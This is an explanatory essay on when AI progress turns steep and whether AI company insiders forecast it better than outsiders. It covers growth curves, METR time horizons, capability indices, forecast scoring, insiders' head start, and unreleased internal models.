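# When AI progress turns steep, and whether AI company insiders forecast it better than outsiders

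## What the steep part of AI progress means and how forecasts of it are scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specific milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or running its research without human help. Timelines differ by decades. People who work at the companies building the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have mostly expected rapid progress sooner than academic researchers, professional forecasters and the public have. Many of them talk about a steep part of the curve, when AI capability grows much faster than before. Some expect it in a year or two, and others think it has already begun.

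Perhaps insiders expect steep progress because they use unreleased models and see internal data. Perhaps they joined AI companies because they already expected it, and hold shares that gain value when other people come to expect it too. Both could be true. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) argue in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that insiders' views are at least some evidence. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt that it will happen by then, so the fact that some of them do think so has to count slightly in favor of it.

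The timing of steep AI progress matters to anyone who has to plan. A legislature that takes four years to pass a law implicitly assumes a timeline, and so does a safety team that picks a six-year research project over a one-year project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later than 2027. Preparing for both possibilities takes more resources than preparing for one, so it is worth estimating their odds accurately.

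### Why an exponential has no steep part

Much talk about the steep part starts from the remark that AI progress is exponential. An exponential curve has the form

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T)

where h0 is the starting value, t is the time since the start and T is the doubling time, which stays fixed. Now move along the curve by s months. The new value is

h(t + s) = 2^(s/T) · h(t)

and the factor 2^(s/T) is the same wherever the move began. The curve from 2026 onward is therefore the curve from 2020 onward with bigger numbers on the vertical axis. Any ordinary plot of it looks flat on the left and steep on the right, and the bend seems to sit near the right-hand edge. Extend the plot by three years and the bend moves three years along, while the part that used to look steep sinks into the flat part. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up is a doubling, the bend disappears and the curve is a straight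 line.

(The absolute gain per month does keep growing. But it grows in proportion to the level already reached, so it never picks out one month as the month when things took off.)

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. A doubling time of 7 months multiplies it by about 3.3 in one year and about 11 in two, while a doubling time of 4 months multiplies it by 8 in one year and 64 in two.

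### Three senses that do pick out a time

Someone who says the steep part begins in 2027 must mean more than "progress is exponential". They could sensibly mean any of three things, and people often switch between them.

In one sense, progress turns steep when AI capability crosses a threshold that people care about. Life changes quickly as a result, even though capability keeps growing at its usual rate. If the length of task an AI can do starts at h0 and doubles every T months, it reaches a level L after T · log2(L/h0) months. For example, if an AI can do tasks that take a person 5 hours and the threshold is four 40-hour weeks, or 160 hours, it needs 5 doublings. These take 35 months at a 7-month doubling time and 20 months at a 4-month one. Because the formula is logarithmic, getting L wrong by a factor of three moves the date by only 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months on the faster trend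 and 11 on the slower.

Another is a lasting fall in the doubling time. If T drops from 7 months to 4 and stays there, the line on the logarithmic plot has a kink at a specific date. The fall has to last, because a single strong model can sit above the trend without changing its slope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring of 2026 with a large jump on coding tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke (or some catching up by Anthropic) and an unusually large training run, which would bring some progress forward without making later progress faster.

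The remaining sense is feedback, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. The researcher Tom Davidson describes this as a loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which yields more capable AI. The loop can be weak at any stage. For example, experiments need chips, so a hundred times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Davidson also separates the claim that AI may soon reach the threshold of being able to do all of AI research from the claim that progress would then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The second claim depends on how strong the loop is, so a person can believe the first and still doubt the second.

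Two quantities describe the loop. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI progress runs than it used to. Acceleration is usually smaller than uplift because progress also depends on computing power, which faster programmers don't add. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and reports Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace. Acceleration can also have causes other than AI, such as more chips or a good new training method. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives separate figures for Anthropic in late 2026: total progress at about twice its historical rate, and a speed-up of about 1.7 times attributed to AI.

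### When each doubling is quicker than the last

The strongest versions of the feedback story have doubling times that go on shrinking. A small example shows how different this is from an exponential. Let the first doubling take 4 months, and let each later doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the total for infinitely many of them is

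4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The first n doublings take 40 · (1 − 0.9^n) months. The level after t months is therefore h0 · (1 − t/40)^(−6.58), where h0 is the starting level. It grows without limit as t approaches 40.

| Months elapsed | Growth if every doubling takes 4 months | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 20 | 32 times | 96 times |
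| 30 | 181 times | about 9,100 times |
| 36 | 512 times | about 3.8 million times |

No real quantity becomes infinite after 40 months, so anything growing along such a curve must fall below it before then, because chips, electricity or ideas run short. The arithmetic doesn't show how high it will get first. The argument is hard to settle early because the two curves differ by only a factor of 1.3 after a full year, which is well inside the measurement error of any AI benchmark. By the time they have clearly separated, only a year or so of the 40 months may be left.

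A simple feedback model produces the same curve. In it, the growth rate of h is proportional to h^k, where k is the strength of the whole feedback loop. Each doubling then takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last, and the 10% example corresponds to a k of only about 0.15. With k at zero, growth is exponential. With k below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last even though AI is helping with the research, so AI speeding up AI research doesn't by itself imply runaway growth.

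### Time horizon

The quantity forecasters argue about most is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained computer tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. AI agents then try each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results to estimate a model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A stricter version uses 80%.

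A model's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can manage, in units of human working time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not how long the model runs. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

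METR's measure covers tasks with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, and the people who set the human times had never seen the projects before. METR therefore compares a model with a new hire or a freelancer. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier work, but how much worse is disputed. The writer Ramez Naam collected figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use on their own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolating the benchmark trend to September 2026 gives tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate. That puts the internal estimate at about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when the same models are compared on both sides. The long horizons in this comparison were converted from a different index rather than measured by METR, so the ratios are rough, but only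 an enormous error in the conversion could close a gap of that size.

Although the time horizon is a limited measure, it has grown fast, and faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon grows about 3.6, 7 and 17 times per year, respectively. The three periods overlap and end at the same point, so they aren't three independent confirmations, and the shortest period contains the fewest models. Still, if growth were a steady exponential with some noise, there would be no particular reason to expect a shorter doubling time each time the starting date moves later.

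Some of the change came from how METR measured it. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and on the old set the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore known much more precisely than the horizons themselves. It could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended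 to take the harder tasks, a possible bias that the analysis did not test.

Models have since become too capable for the existing tasks to measure well, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported both fast gains and growing difficulty in measuring them. The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on the checkable tasks. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This result is more interesting for the feedback sense of "steep", because choosing what to test next is a large part of research.

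In April 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated the current doubling time at 4 months (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) and 4.5 months (Eli Lifland's), down from 5.5, rather than simply adopting the 89-day figure. Their estimates imply roughly 6- to 8-fold growth a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can mislead, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines 37 of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmarks differ in difficulty and most models have taken only some of them, so a plain average would not compare models fairly. Epoch instead uses a method from the statistics of school examinations. In a companion index for mathematics, it gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a (how well it separates strong models from weak ones). The chance of a right answer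 is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the results together. The ECI scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, from a set of internal tests that is probably larger than Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that the AECI gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's index gives more weight to mathematics at the top end. The difference can affect how fast progress appears. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. On Epoch's, it looked roughly on trend, though outsiders had worked out that figure by converting Anthropic's own numbers. METR later found that progress on the AECI had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark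 Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the most careful public test of whether the general trend has sped up too. Epoch took four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. To avoid rewarding curves that only fit past data, Epoch fitted each one to the early AI models, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

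Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which arrived in 2024. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. This is fairly good evidence for steepness in the doubling-time sense. It is much weaker evidence for feedback, because companies adopted reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer in the same few months, and any of these could have changed the slope without AI doing research. Several curves that bend upward fit nearly as well as the two lines, so the data don't show whether the speedup was a single step or is still going on.

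WeirdML showed no acceleration at all. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and the companies have not aimed their training at conditions like that. The three measures that did speed up are all heavy on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and reinforcement learning works best. (There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.)

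A more basic objection is that one point of ECI may not be the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 150, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so whether progress looks exponential or seems to hit a wall depends on the measure. This is right, and the two measures above illustrate it, since a steady trend is a straight line in ECI and an exponential in time horizon. But some features of progress don't depend on the units. Stretching the axis smoothly can straighten any smooth curve, but it can't remove a sudden kink or change the date on which a model first does a particular job.

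Revenue is an alternative measure with a proper unit, but faster growth in the combined total doesn't show that any one company has accelerated. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026, which implies a shrinking doubling time. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10. Even if both rates stayed constant, the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

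### The milestones and the forecasters

The forecasts repeatedly use three capability thresholds from the AI Futures Project. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AC and SAR differ mostly in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results.

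Turning a measured trend into one of these dates takes further judgement. Kokotajlo first assumed that AC would need a horizon of three years of human work at 80% success, then cut that to one year in early 2026. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They also say people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upward. Those who think it should argue that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over weeks should be able to do so over months. A reader of Todd's essay replied that a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't necessarily ready to lead a project that lasts years. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast from uplift among programmers, extrapolating (uplift − 1) until it reaches the level expected of an AC.

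The forecasts worth comparing come from seven groups of people. Company leaders see the most and have the most to gain from being believed. Their employees see unreleased models in daily use, but often see only their own part of the work. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. The best-known of them is Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Outsiders with access have seen a company's private data without working there. METR's evaluators had such access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it. Other AI researchers, mostly in universities, understand the technology but don't see the internal results. Superforecasters were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and usually know less about AI.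 The last group is the public, whose forecasts are collected through opinion polls.

### Scoring a forecast

Comparing these groups requires forecasts that can turn out wrong. A resolvable question names a quantity, a source that will publish it, and a date. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, gave a good example on January 14, 2026: what will be the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year? The median answer, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The forecast therefore gave every possible result a range with a definite probability: 20% for above about 40 hours, 30% for 24 to about 40, 30% for about 15 to 24, and 20% for below about 15.

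By early March METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three of Cotra's percentiles. Even a well-made question can become hard to score if the test it relies on can no longer measure new models precisely by the deadline.

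The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If Ann gives 80% to some milestone by December and Bob gives 30%, and it happens, Ann scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Bob scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't happen, Ann scores 0.64 and Bob 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.) The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

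The Brier score penalizes confident misses heavily. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If the group's later estimate of 1.7 is correct, that forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. One question is weak evidence, since things with a 4% chance do happen. Averaging over many questions usually helps, but it works less well for AI than for geopolitics because the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. In a fast year, people who predicted fast progress are right on nearly all of them, so thirty questions from one year may carry not much more information than three or four.

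Two people with the same forecast can seem to disagree if one quotes the most likely year (the mode) and the other quotes the date by which the chance reaches 50% (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, and the median is the end of 2030. This forecaster can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and also that the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of 2029. Most AI timelines have this lopsided shape, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but might arrive very late.

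Forecasts like "AGI by 2030" are mostly too vague to score. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means very roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but speakers set the bar in very different places. They may also be timing different events. Mowshowitz lists six, from the building of a system with certain abilities, through its effects on the physical world, to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Forecasters often say only that something "could" or "may well" happen, without giving a probability. Forecasts are also often conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a government-ordered pause would leave that forecast neither right nor wrong. Even more carefully defined milestones such as AC and SAR are hard to check, because they depend on what a company would choose if it had to, and a company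 may never face the choice or may not disclose its answer.

Forecasts that come with a detailed path can be partly scored years before their final milestone falls due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with the scenario's and found it moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At those rates, events that the scenario puts 24 months away take about 37 or 32 months. But this method checks only the early part of the path. A scenario in which progress takes off in the third year can be right about everything in the first year and still be wrong about the take-off.

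## What AI company employees know before the public does

The strongest reason to trust insiders' timelines is that insiders see things nobody else can. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic may have worked for months with a model that the public hasn't heard of. How much this should count depends on how far ahead insiders are. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris estimates their head start at 2.5 months. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and follows the companies from outside.

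### The job and the crystal ball

Shlegeris compares the private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier AI company to a crystal ball that shows everything Shlegeris would know some months from now without the job, including rumours. Shlegeris's median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

The ball shows every company's releases, papers and gossip up to the chosen date. The job gives much more detail, but only about one company, so someone at Anthropic hears about an OpenAI model roughly when everyone else does. Companies also keep things from their own staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from a well-informed outsider's to the chief executive's. If the lead in months grows in proportion to knowledge, which it may not, even a chief executive is less than five months ahead of that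 outsider.

The estimate draws on three kinds of knowledge, of which safety practice matters most. Employees know far more than the public about how companies train current models to behave as intended, what goes wrong, and how the companies respond. For example, the public knows very little about how frontier companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees told Shlegeris that such information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI, while others said it hadn't changed theirs much.

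Knowledge of what the newest models can do ranks second. Knowledge of algorithms and model design comes last, because Shlegeris doubts that the companies have many secret techniques. The main evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data.

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Both comparisons also include only closed models that companies have released, and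 many open-weight developers train on the outputs of stronger models, which lets them copy results without knowing the methods. So companies could be keeping somewhat more of their technique secret than a four-month gap suggests.

The 2.5-month figure is a limited measure of foresight about timelines. Shlegeris was asking what would be useful for making AI go well, and the largest part of the answer, safety practice, has little bearing on when AI will automate research. The figure also depends on who is looking ahead. Shlegeris often talks to company researchers and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks, so someone who only reads the news would need to see further ahead to learn as much as they would from working at a company. The comparison also leaves out what people learn by running their own experiments on a new model. The company staff Shlegeris asked gave a similar median, but nobody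 has done a proper survey, and Shlegeris is openly unsure of the number.

### How long particular secrets lasted

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, seven months before the public got the model in March 2023. OpenAI spent those months testing the model, including with adversarial attacks, and improving it, so the released version differed slightly from the August one. But employees could already see that a larger model had turned out qualitatively more intelligent than many people expected, which was the main thing a forecaster would have wanted to know.

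The longest documented lag involves o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company trained with reinforcement learning. Shlegeris counts ten months, from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The method stayed private for that long, though OpenAI didn't necessarily have a finished model the whole time. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. Rivals worked out the method after o1's release. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a recurring cycle, in which one company jumps ahead and the others then work out what it did and close the gap.

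It is harder to tell when insiders learned of the scaling laws. A scaling law predicts how a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that most large models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. They had trained over 400 models and found that each doubling of a model's size should come with a doubling of its training text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about these scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris doesn't say how long before, and no other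 source confirms the claim.

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the new rule cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance as under the old one by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of Google's PaLM. For a company whose training runs grow fourfold a year, knowing the new rule early would have been worth between five months and a year of growth. That is a considerable advantage, but it comes only once, because the rule improves the next model without speeding up later progress.

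PaLM also shows that such knowledge spreads unevenly, even between Google and DeepMind, which had the same parent company. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, days after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. It had trained PaLM on only 1.44 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, against about 20 for Chinchilla. Either the PaLM team did not know of DeepMind's result or they learned of it too late to change the training run.

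The most recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. Shlegeris says that Anthropic published its test results one month after internal use began, but the dates in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) show a gap of six weeks. Staff got an early version on February 24, and the results came out on April 7. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. Most outsiders could not use a model of this class until June, three and a half months after staff could. Anthropic then released a newer model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone. Reading the results is enough for most forecasting, though hands-on use reveals weaknesses that may not be visible in the scores.

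These lags of seven months, ten months and six weeks suggest that secrets don't last as long as they used to, and Shlegeris thinks competition is the main cause. But these are a few cases that people remember because the models were important. Some delay between internal use and release is routine. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used inside their companies before release.

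### Things that surprised insiders too

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff had already had GPT-4 for three months and should have been better placed than anyone to judge how the public would take to a chatbot. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, quotes an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a million users within five days, so even that guess was too low by a factor of at least ten.

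OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. Willison (2025) collects later interviews in which Brockman recalled that "none of us were that enamored by it" and the researcher Jan Leike described the team as surprised and trying to catch up. Perhaps ChatGPT seemed dull to employees because they had seen something better. But a product's success also depends on millions of people outside the company, and employees had no private information about them. This matters for forecasts of jobs, revenue or economic growth, which require more than knowing what a model can do.

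The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Shlegeris recalls that it was much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees' private information was about their own companies' models. It may even have made their forecasts worse, since people who believe that their company holds the important secrets have less reason to watch what others are doing.

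### What a head start is worth to a forecast

Suppose a milestone is ten doublings beyond the best public model, and capability doubles every 4 months. An outsider who knows both facts expects the milestone in 40 months. An employee has seen an internal model that is 2.5 months ahead. This is 2.5/4 = 0.625 of a doubling, so the internal model is about 1.5 times as capable as the public one on whatever scale is doubling. With 9.375 doublings left, the employee expects the milestone in 9.375 × 4 = 37.5 months. This is 2.5 months earlier than the outsider's forecast, the same as the internal model's lead.

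If the outsider instead has the level right but thinks the doubling time is 7 months, they expect the milestone in 70 months, and learning the true doubling time moves that date by 30 months. The shift is large because an error in the doubling time is repeated for every remaining doubling, unlike an error in today's level, which counts only once.

| Doublings to go | Months at a 4-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time | Shift from learning the rate | Shift from seeing the level 2.5 months early |
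|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 2.5 |

Seeing a model early helps a forecaster nearly as much as knowing the rate of progress when a milestone is only one doubling away, but it hardly matters for distant milestones. Outsiders who know that companies usually run a couple of months ahead can also correct for this without private information, by subtracting that time from their forecasts. So when an insider expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 and an outsider expects it in 2040, early access to models can't explain the difference. They must disagree about the rate or about how many doublings remain.

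Private information is therefore most valuable when it concerns the rate of progress. But some of the best evidence on the rate is public, including METR's published figures, which show the doubling time falling from 7 months to roughly 4. Employees have an advantage when the rate is about to change for reasons visible only from inside, such as a new training method that works or a sudden increase in how much research the company's own models do. The reasoning method was probably the most valuable secret of the last few years because knowing about it gave employees early notice of a change in the rate of progress as well as of a better model.

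Private information of this kind can also be a reason to forecast later dates. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Some fast scenarios had relied partly on such gains, so anyone who believed those scenarios would have had to lengthen their timeline.

Even with all the data, a change of rate is hard to recognise. Suppose that each measurement of a model can be wrong by half a doubling in either direction. Two measurements can then mislead by a full doubling between them, and a 4-month trend gets one doubling ahead of a 7-month trend only after

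1 / (1/4 − 1/7) ≈ 9.3 months.

An employee who sees each model 2.5 months early reaches that point 2.5 months before an outsider. During those months, the employee's forecast may be more accurate by years. The outsider then catches up if the company is still publishing its results.

Mythos Preview is an example of the difficulty. Anthropic had more information about the model than anyone else, but its estimates of how much progress on its own capability index had sped up differed by more than a factor of two. The estimate was 1.86 times if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. Anthropic concluded that the gains were above the previous trend and that something other than AI-accelerated research had caused them. It also said that it held its overall conclusion about automated research with less confidence than for any earlier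 model.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public version was therefore close to the private estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. If so, news of the faster pace took at most a few months to become public, which is about what Shlegeris's estimate would predict.

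Outsiders had reason to discount a chief executive's word, because the company stood to gain from it. They took more notice in November, when METR's evaluators, who had seen the internal evidence, put progress at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines. That was the right response if they believed it, because ten doublings that would take 40 months at the old rate would take 20 at twice that rate, if the faster rate lasts.

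### Whether the head start will grow

Shlegeris expects the employees' advantage to shrink in the short run and then perhaps grow a great deal. At present, a company that withholds its best model loses customers to competitors. But if one company gets clearly ahead because its models are speeding up its research, it will face less pressure to release them. It could sell weaker products and use the strongest model to develop the next one. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* made a similar argument earlier, warning that the most capable systems could become invisible to the public and policymakers.

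In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes two ways the gap between internal and public models could widen. First, when progress is faster, the same release delay means a bigger difference in capability. With a 7-month doubling time, a model 2.5 months ahead is 1.3 times as capable as the public one, and with a 2-month doubling time it is 2.4 times as capable. Second, Patel suspects that the delay will grow, because releasing a model takes effort away from research. The company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model on things like slide design that don't help with AI research. If the delay grew to six months while capability doubled every two, the internal model would be 8 times as capable as anything outsiders could use.

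In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and 20% expected companies to release them. One participant predicted that companies would never release their largest models and would use them to train cheaper models for sale.

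By late 2026 there were signs that AI companies had begun withholding stronger models from the public. Anthropic's August risk report mentioned an internal system labelled Model 2, which the company described as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 by itself is fairly weak evidence of a new policy.

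Three months later, the gap sounded much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. The sources are anonymous, many of them are frightened of the models, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But their account has independent support, because an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented in November. The motive also differs from the one in Patel's argument. Companies that hold a model back because they can't make it safe enough will widen the gap whether or not they want an advantage over competitors.

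But the public knows about all of this. Anthropic disclosed Model 2, the companies announced their mathematical results, and two dozen people were willing to talk to a journalist. Since the spring, the gap between internal and public models has probably widened more than the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. Outsiders in December 2026 know that the internal models are well ahead, but they mostly lack the series of dated scores they would need to estimate how fast those models are improving.

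Companies also face some pressure to be more open. A California law, SB 53, requires them to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally, although the reports go to a state office. Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. This would remove most of the employees' head start on the models that matter most for the feedback loop. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the evaluators have started work and proposes making such access a legal requirement. They may come to know as much about the rate of progress as the staff do, but how much everyone else learns from them depends on what they can publish. In its November assessment, METR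 had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

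## Dated predictions by the heads of AI companies

Chief executives of AI companies see as much of their companies' private evidence as anyone, and few people forecast as publicly. Many listeners treat these forecasts as advertising, and they have some reason to, because confident experts have been setting and missing deadlines for AI since the 1950s.

### Earlier deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were professors who needed research grants but had no shares to sell, so people can be far too optimistic about AI without a commercial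 motive.

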